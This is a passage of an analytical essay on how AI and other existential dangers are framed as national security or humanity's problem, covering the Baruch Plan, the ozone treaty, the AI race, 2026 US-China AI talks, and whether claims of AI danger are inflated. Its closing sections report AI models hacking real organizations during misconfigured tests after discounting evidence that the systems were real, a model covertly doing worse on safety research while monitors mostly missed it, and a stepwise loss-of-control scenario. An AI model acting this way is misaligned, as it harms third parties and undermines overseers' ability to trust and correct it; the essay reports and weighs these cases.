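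In his account, two descriptions of the same danger compete inside each government. In the first, the weapon or technology threatens everybody and the remedy is mutual restraint, while in the second, the threat is an enemy who gets it first and the remedy is to be stronger than that enemy. A government can't give priority to both, because a state that gives up a weapon is exposed if its rival keeps one. When governments prioritize the second, they fail to remove the danger and often make it worse by racing.

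Sears examined ten cases, three of them in detail. In four, states did at least part of what those raising the alarm called for: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the fear that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests). The other six were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

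### The bomb in 1946

Of the failed attempts at agreement between rivals, international control of atomic energy most resembles what some campaigners now want for AI. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the subject, with both American and Soviet support. That March, a group of American advisers worked out a plan. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. They thought inspectors alone would miss cheating, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Under their plan, an international authority would own or control the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and nations would do only the harmless work. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, which would give other countries some warning.

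Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, told the commission in June that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Under his revised version of the plan, violators would face swift punishment with no Security Council veto to protect them, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. Each proposal would have left the other side exposed in the meantime. In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

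This fits Sears's thesis well, since both delegations spoke of saving mankind and neither would accept being weaker during the transition. But Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the United Nations had discussed the issue. He probably would have wanted one however Baruch described the problem. If so, rivalry caused both the national framing and the failure to agree, and the framing had little effect.

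### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but European producers resisted and international talks moved slowly. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only halved the use of CFCs. A 1990 amendment required a full phase-out. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the protocol while they still had thousands of missiles aimed at each other.

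The agreement had several advantages that the bomb talks lacked. No army depended on CFCs, so giving them up did not make a country easier to invade. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times the costs, and would still far exceed them if the United States acted alone.

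Sears can count this as a success for the appeal to humanity, and the image of a hole in the ozone layer surely helped. But no military rivalry stood in the way, and the American government had good selfish reasons to act. AI is much more like nuclear weapons in both respects.

### What can ten cases prove?

Chance is a poor explanation for Sears's pattern. The national description lost in four of the ten cases, and those were exactly the four in which states acted. If framing had nothing to do with the outcome, that match would occur only one time in 210, because there are 210 ways to choose four cases out of ten.

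However, that calculation assumes that the ten cases were independent and were judged independently, and neither was true. Four of the cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they share governments, treaties and causes. Sears himself judged both which framing had won and whether states had done enough, and in most cases he already knew the outcome. Knowing that talks collapsed makes it easy to notice the nationalist speeches that came before. The AI case was also still unfolding when he wrote.

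Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons is evidence against the thesis that a national security framing hinders agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, at a time of intense rivalry, because it served their national interests. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and Moscow particularly feared a West German one.

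Critics also say that Sears built his conclusion into his definition of failure. In his terms, an appeal to humanity fails when someone with standing presents a danger as existential and offers a way out, but states don't respond strongly enough to remove the danger. It is therefore true by definition, and not a finding about the world, that humanity remains in danger whenever an appeal fails. People who rely on the thesis concede this but reply, correctly, that whether national framing *causes* the failure is still a factual question. The definition also draws attention away from cases in which governments ignore the appeal to humanity but reduce the danger anyway, for reasons of their own.

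### Aschenbrenner's race

Critics soon used Sears's thesis to criticize *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over the final stage of development in something like a new Manhattan Project. He dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way".

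His argument is better than those quotations suggest. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of AI researchers. A developer could then run huge numbers of these systems at once and compress years of progress into months. The resulting technology might give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, so a government that came second might never catch up. He also thought that the leading companies guarded their models so badly that China could steal the crucial one just before it mattered.

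On this view, a lead also helps safety because it gives the leader time to be cautious. A developer that stops for six months to work out why its system is misbehaving will still be ahead if its lead was two years, but will be overtaken if it was two months. Somebody who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has a reason to want tight security and a wide American lead. Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States, once it had such a lead, could offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

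Much depends on how long it takes to make such a system safe. A one-year lead is enough if the work takes six months, but if it takes ten years, no likely lead is enough and only an agreement with rivals would provide the time. Aschenbrenner's disagreement with many of his critics on this point matters more than how often he used the word "humanity". He was optimistic that researchers could solve the problem quickly with help from AI itself, and they are not.

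Aschenbrenner's argument also requires the leading country to use its lead to be cautious, and the historical record on that is poor. By late 1944, Allied intelligence officers had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the Manhattan Project, yet work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of this news. American leaders also kept adding missiles after satellites had shown that the United States had more than the Soviet Union. In Aschenbrenner's defense, the United States did offer to share control of atomic energy when no other country had the bomb, although on terms that Stalin was unlikely to accept.

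The critics' most serious charge is that the essay could help create the race it describes. If Chinese leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate them, they have reason to race too, or to attack before the Americans finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their deterrence proposal on the possibility of such an attack. But Aschenbrenner could still be right about what the technology can do, and Chinese leaders would have noticed its military value without him. He later founded an investment firm that bets on AI, which is a reason to check his forecasts carefully.

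### How companies use the race

Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge of the AI race, but companies have more often cited the race to argue for less regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the idea behind this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that a country should drop safety rules that slow its developers, win the race, and fix any resulting problems afterward.

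Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, draws much of his evidence from what companies wrote in early 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for a national AI plan:

| | Security argument | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws |
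| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law to override state laws on frontier models |
| Amazon | Economic and national security | Policies that favor "technological dynamism and open markets" |
| Anthropic | China's progress on powerful dual-use AI | Fewer barriers to deployment and more energy, but also federal capacity to assess powerful models |

Anthropic's submission fits the pattern only in part, because the company used the same rivalry to ask for more government testing. The submissions show that companies thought the argument would please the White House, but not that it changed policy. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's AI order in January, before the companies wrote.

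A better test came that spring, when the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The argument about competition with China evidently persuaded the president more than it persuaded senators, whose own states had written the laws.

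Abiri also tests three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation much, and that winning without safeguards makes a country safer. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures compare test scores, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael still put the American lead at six to twelve months. Aschenbrenner could accept that any lead is short and reply that a few months matter a lot if the decisive period lasts only a few months.

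Abiri is more persuasive about how each country uses the other's concessions as an excuse. He finds a milder version of the same reasoning in Beijing, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri admits that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial because officials deliberate in private. Chinese regulators have also written more about loss of control since 2023, which is hard to explain if rivalry only weakens rules.

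### How safe is safe enough?

Rivalry can lower safety standards even if nobody repeals a law. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) compares today's practice with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr wanted society to decide how much risk it would accept before engineers judged whether a machine was safe. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life, and a much stricter design target of about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.

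In Starr's scheme, experts estimate the risk, and a democratic society decides whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs. They think developers use a race with China and speculative talk of extinction to excuse loose standards, and have redefined terms such as "safety" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). This could weaken armed forces, because an enemy can exploit an unreliable model. Their best argument is that Americans worked out risk thresholds for nuclear technology during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone can't justify doing without them.

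Hegseth's acceptance of "imperfect alignment", with no limit on how often systems may fail, is close to what Khlaaf and West feared. But the Cold War precedent is less reassuring than they suggest. Starr's figures were for civilian power stations. In the weapons program, the government exploded bombs in the open air until 1962, and the fallout reached soldiers and families living downwind of the Nevada test site. This history supports their fear that rivalry lowers standards more strongly than it supports their claim that the United States once resisted that pressure.

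### Giving up germ weapons first

A government can also protect everyone for selfish reasons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same. His advisers considered germs unreliable in battle and thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American program how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

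Sears counts biological weapons among the partial successes, but his definition tends to hide the fact that Nixon's decision needed no consensus among the great powers and only a little concern for humanity. American restraint removed one source of danger and helped establish a norm, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention had no system of inspections. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people.

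For AI, the closest equivalents are measures that benefit a country even if its rivals cheat, such as guarding a model against theft or testing it for dangerous abilities before release. The value of a long pause in development, by contrast, depends on what China does, at least for anyone who believes the lead in AI matters.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues more generally, using nuclear weapons as the case, that states should put the survival of humanity first, but will do so only if they can present it as a matter of their own national security. In principle this should be easy, because a nuclear war that ended civilization would end the nations too. He thinks nuclear powers resist because their weapons have become part of how they see themselves. If he is right, campaigners who avoid the language of national security are giving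 up the only argument that could work.

Fear has sometimes led enemies to negotiate. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis took the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline", and signed a treaty against nuclear tests above ground. Each still regarded the other as its main enemy, but they had also come to fear a war that threatened both.

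### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the talks on security grounds, because the talks offered insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

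The talks sped up in September, after AI models broke into outside systems over the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Four days later he proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

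Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text still uses "AI", as shown in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets it beside the American text.

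James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said the United States and China might cooperate because the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). This is still a national security argument because it concerns protecting two nations, but the threat is AI rather than either country.

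Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

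Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

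That agreement may be narrower than it sounds. In the same interview, Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and later to "major" military actions and operations. A drone picking its own target would probably not count as a major operation, so the narrower version would leave the Pentagon free to build most of the autonomous weapons it wants. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on such weapons. But even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

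The year's record is mixed:

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Agreed in September, with thresholds and staffing unexplained |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, by Bessent's account |
| Access to AI chips | Left out of the September talks; the United States tightened its controls on November 16 |
| Limits on building more powerful AI | None agreed; Trump opposes global rules |

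The first two rows support the argument that fear can bring rivals together, because they concern dangers that would hurt both countries and neither has to give up an advantage. The last two support Sears, because they concern which country will be stronger. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts said the new chip restrictions would test the détente. Bessent kept the two kinds of subject apart. He said that human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

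The talks don't clearly test either theory, because the two leaders also wanted a trade truce. The first AI dialogue took place within their trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and they might have agreed to a vague channel on almost any subject that autumn. A better test will come when one side has something to lose by sending a warning. For example, American models have found weaknesses in internet cryptography that may endanger Chinese banks as well as American ones, but a detailed warning to Beijing would also help its codebreakers.

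### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears treated the security of humanity as the better goal, and in a 2020 essay he proposed a policy framework for it called "existential security". In *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) doubt that making humanity the thing to be protected would make security politics harmless. They point out that humanity can't speak for itself, so somebody has to decide what threatens it and what to do. They fear that "a global security elite" would decide, working within the existing hierarchy of states, and that the interests of the strongest would be treated as everyone's.

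Their other objection builds on Corry's distinction between threats and risks. An emergency directed against one enemy can end when that enemy is beaten, but an emergency meant to remove every condition that might someday make extinction possible has no natural end or obvious boundary. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies so destructive that preventing their misuse could require surveillance of the entire planet. An effective ban on superintelligence could raise a similar problem if the necessary computing power became cheap, because inspectors would then have to watch a great many computers.

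The Baruch Plan shows that the worry is realistic. Baruch spoke for mankind, but his plan would have let the only country with the bomb keep it until the last stage. Gromyko's objection was self-serving, but he had a point. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan complained about inequality in AI for similar reasons. A treaty that froze AI at today's level to protect humanity would also preserve the advantage of the few leading countries and companies.

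Hobson and Corry describe a danger but do not claim it is inevitable. National security agencies already operate in secret, have weapons and are used to deciding for others, so framing AI as a national security threat would not avoid the concentration of power. Much also depends on an agreement's terms. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the 1990 amendment set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help with the cost. Governments protected the ozone layer without creating a world authority with powers far beyond that task.

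## Are the claims about AI danger inflated?

Most of the requests for money, authority or restraint described so far rest on one of four claims: that China is about to overtake the United States in AI, that AI makes cyberattacks a severe danger, that autonomous weapons will decide wars, and that AI may escape human control. Evidence from the past two years bears on all four, though some of it is secret.

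People can also err in the other direction. Threat *deflation* means presenting a danger as smaller, later or less certain than the evidence supports, and an organization has a motive for it when the danger would slow its own programs. Reassurances therefore need the same scrutiny as warnings. The five questions drawn from the historical cases get these answers:

| | China overtaking | AI cyberattacks | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control |
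|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Contractors, companies that want lighter rules | Security agencies, sellers of defenses | Pentagon drone office, drone makers | Campaigners, safety-testing firms |
| Outside checks | Good for released models, poor for military use | Good for attacks, very poor for the broken cryptography | Good for Ukraine, none for classified systems | Partial, since companies mostly report on themselves |
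| Amounts and dates | Rarely | Some dates, few amounts | Yes for Replicator, hardly any since | Probabilities over decades |
| Remedy fits | In part | Yes | For cheap drones, yes; for full autonomy, less clearly | Testing, yes; a pause, only if rivals join or the lead is long |
| Revision | Little | Yes | Little | Some |

### Is China about to overtake the United States?

Researchers can measure a lead in months by taking the best Chinese model's results on a wide set of tests and looking up when an American model first did as well. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that by this measure Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had varied between four and fourteen months, and an American model had been in front the whole time. Emil Michael's May estimate of six to twelve months is in the same range. In early December, the strongest public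 models still came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers made the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, but these were also some months behind.

To overtake the Americans, Chinese developers would have to improve faster than them for a sustained period, and they have less computing power. Another Epoch study found that about 75 percent of the capacity of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent in China in early 2025, although it covered only a fraction of the machines in use. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays at seven months, because developers improve more in that time when progress speeds up.

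On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models "at an industrial scale". *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

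Nobody has published a figure for how much the copying helped. Anthropic separately blamed seven laboratories in China for campaigns against its model Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one factor among several, though each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own answer.

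If the official is right, the accusation weakens the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. A company that learns from another company's model has to wait for that model to exist. Copying can bring it close quickly, but it needs its own research to overtake that model. Heavy copying would mean that Chinese developers are weaker than their test scores suggest and that blocking the copying would widen the American lead. That is a good reason to protect American models from mass querying.

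The forecast also serves people who want opposite things. Jacob Helberg and his fellow commissioners cited a race with China when they asked for a Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". He wanted Washington to let his company sell more chips in China. Huang softened the remark within hours, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Even if China were about to win, that alone would not settle whether the United States should sell it chips.

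The claim that China is about to overtake the United States is inflated if it refers to the most capable models. But China could catch up if American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers did not, and the Pentagon's objection to a one-sided slowdown depends only on this weaker claim. The 2021 commission forecast that China could lead within ten years, which may still happen by 2031.

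Outsiders can't judge whether the claims about *military* AI are inflated. A military with slightly worse models could still make better use of them, and outsiders can't compare how the Chinese and American militaries use theirs, because the Chinese military publishes so little and the American one classifies its most relevant programs.

### A forecast that came true in three weeks

On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was finding software flaws at a remarkable rate, and the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks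 in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks after the forecast, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed an increase since September. The forecast therefore partly described a change that was already under way. The agency did not publish a count, so outsiders can't tell how large the "marked rise" was.

The attackers use software that security firms built to test their clients' defenses. They connect it to a cheap open model, or to a better one through an illegal reseller, and set AI agents to search a network for a way in. The agents work faster than people, try everything, learn from each failure and cost little to run. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

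The NCSC also described the limits of the danger. It wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave typical attackers only abilities they could already get, and that the agents are noisy and so easy to detect. Organizations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks by following standard advice. An agency that wanted to frighten people into giving it more power probably wouldn't write this. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) shows that the agency does want organizations to spend more on security, but most of that money would go to repairing their own systems. The same announcement predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so unlike Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor", the prediction could be proved wrong by a known date.

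The NCSC had earlier judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the ability to break into networks, and this has happened. The agency's concern grew again on December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute. Such a test is a mock network, usually with a weakness planted for the model to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that this one had none planted, so the models had to find their own. This makes the reassuring remark about familiar weaknesses less likely to stay true, though it doesn't show that the models could do the same against a real company whose staff are watching for intruders.

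### What did the companies find in the cryptography?

On December 2 the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason was the AI companies' discoveries about codes now in use. On the same day the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, sees a conflict between the two statements. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, says a warning like this from the NSA is "quite rare".

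Both statements can be true, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. In a formula from the mathematician Michele Mosca, information has to stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and somebody will be able to break it in *z* years. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. A ministry whose cables must stay secret for ten years, and which needs four years to change its systems, is already late if an attack is thirteen years away. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later.

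There is fairly good evidence that the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on December 3 that it was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so this was a close ally's second opinion, not an independent discovery. Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers had each found weaknesses separately. They did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, but two rivals are less likely to both be wrong than one company is. The NSA would also have had little reason to invent the threat, since its own codebreaking gets harder as the world switches to stronger codes.

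How bad the weaknesses are is another matter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possibilities:

- a new way to break current codes with an ordinary computer, which would be serious if it were efficient
- a better method for quantum computers, so that a smaller or less reliable one would be enough
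- better correction of the errors that quantum computers make, which would bring a useful one closer

He added that no public information made any of these more plausible than the others. The companies' statement narrowed the possibilities slightly by placing the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" of the codes. That seems to rule out error correction, but leaves open whether an attacker needs a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of current codes, was affected. The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version that banks use.

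The remedy does not depend much on the answer, since replacing the old codes makes sense in all three cases. However, two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Operators would be wise to install the new codes in a way that lets them switch again.

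The people with full information have reacted in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its old target of 2030 for high-priority systems, though Whitehouse said nobody should treat it as optional. He also said he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check this or judge whether officials are overstating or understating the danger.

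### The outages of November

The public did inflate the danger of one series of outages. Email, banking and air travel failed in quick succession between November 11 and 17, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic buying.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports what the affected organizations have said so far about the causes. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had nothing to do with it. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Apple had an internal update that went wrong. The government said there was "zero" sign that the failures were linked or that an attacker had caused them. The organizations have reputations to protect, but a botched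 update is embarrassing too, so embarrassment alone would not explain their accounts.

AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. An internal NSA network went down on November 17 during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Researchers had found those flaws with AI. Whitehouse had predicted something like this when he told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates for flaws that AI uncovers, as The Record reported. AI can therefore cause an outage without any attack, by making defenders rush to patch their systems.

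An unclassified CIA system also suffered a real attack around this time. Nobody has said publicly who was responsible or whether they used AI.

On this evidence, the claim that AI has turned cyberattacks into a severe danger is sound. Attacks are cheaper and more frequent, and one of the foundations of online security needs replacing sooner than expected. The evidence does not support the older fear of a single attack that disables a country. The events that most resembled such an attack, during a week in November, turned out to be a series of ordinary faults.

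### Will autonomous weapons decide wars?

Contractors present AI as the difference between winning and losing. Pentagon officials seldom say this so bluntly, though Michael's "Speed defines victory in the AI era" comes close. The war in Ukraine is the best place to check the claim. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. Many of the successful strikes depended on support from artillery and other weapons.

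Nearly all of these drones had a human pilot. Autonomy mattered mostly in the last few hundred meters, where jamming tends to cut the radio link. A pilot picks a target, and software then steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such software could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. This is a large gain, but a person still chooses what to attack. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by controlling drones through long fiber-optic cables.

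Drones have not decided the war in Ukraine. In 2025 both sides used millions of them, and Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. When both armies have plenty of drones, they mainly make it dangerous for anyone to move, which favors the defender. Azerbaijan's 2020 war against Armenia is better evidence that drones can decide a war. Azerbaijan had modern drones, some of which could home in on radar signals without help, and Armenia had few defenses against them. Azerbaijan won in 44 days, but it also had far more money and Turkish support, and its infantry had to take the decisive town of Shusha on foot. A big advantage in drones can clearly help to win a war, but so far it seems to matter much less whether the drones fly themselves.

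The Pentagon's Replicator program tested how quickly the military could get such weapons. Announcing it in August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said it would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She deserves credit for giving an amount and a date that could be checked. Congress provided roughly $1 billion over two years, and in November 2024 the department said the program was on track. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

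The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. Coordinating different companies' drones through software also proved difficult. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and flew over its deck.

Replicator's missed deadline shows that the Pentagon was overconfident about both the technology and its own abilities. It does not show that autonomous weapons are useless, and people who think the Pentagon buys too slowly can cite it as evidence. Officials then moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which they requested $54.6 billion, without publishing a full account of what had gone wrong. General Marks, who runs the group, gave legislators no comparable target in his written statement.

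The claim about *autonomous* weapons is inflated for the wars fought so far, though armies do need cheap drones and defenses against them. Weapons that find their own targets could still be decisive in a war over Taiwan, where jamming would be intense and distances long. All of the group's systems are classified, so the evidence that would settle this is too. Officials may have been too relaxed about cheap drones in the past. Air forces and navies that want crewed aircraft and large ships have an interest in playing down a $100,000 weapon that can cripple either.

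### When models broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies entered outside computer systems during tests. In July, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four more cases, which Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation and asked them to carry out hacking exercises. A misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the real internet, and the models attacked real organizations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

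Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had come across evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it to finish the task. A human security tester who noticed the same thing would be expected to stop. Anthropic therefore did not fully excuse the models on the grounds that they had done what they were asked in a test that people had set up wrongly. The company had little to gain commercially from this conclusion, having filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks later. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident that British government testers reported.

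None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the models and did. To judge what the incidents say about extinction, it helps to set out what would have to happen:

1. A model acts against its operators' intentions.
2. It gets into systems that it has no permission to use.
3. It hides what it is doing, or carries on when people try to stop it.
4. It obtains enough money, computing power or human help to keep running on its own.
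5. It then does harm on a scale that kills everyone or leaves people permanently powerless.

The incidents are good evidence for the second step and some evidence for a mild form of the first. On the third, OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. That behavior was covert, but it did not involve escape. There is no public evidence that a model has achieved the fourth or fifth step.

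Small disagreements about the remaining steps produce very large disagreements about the result. Someone who gives each of the last three steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets one in eight, while someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets one in a thousand. The method also tends to underestimate the risk, because the steps are not independent (a model good enough to hide is probably good at getting money) and because disaster could come by a route not on the list.

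### What are the experts' estimates worth?

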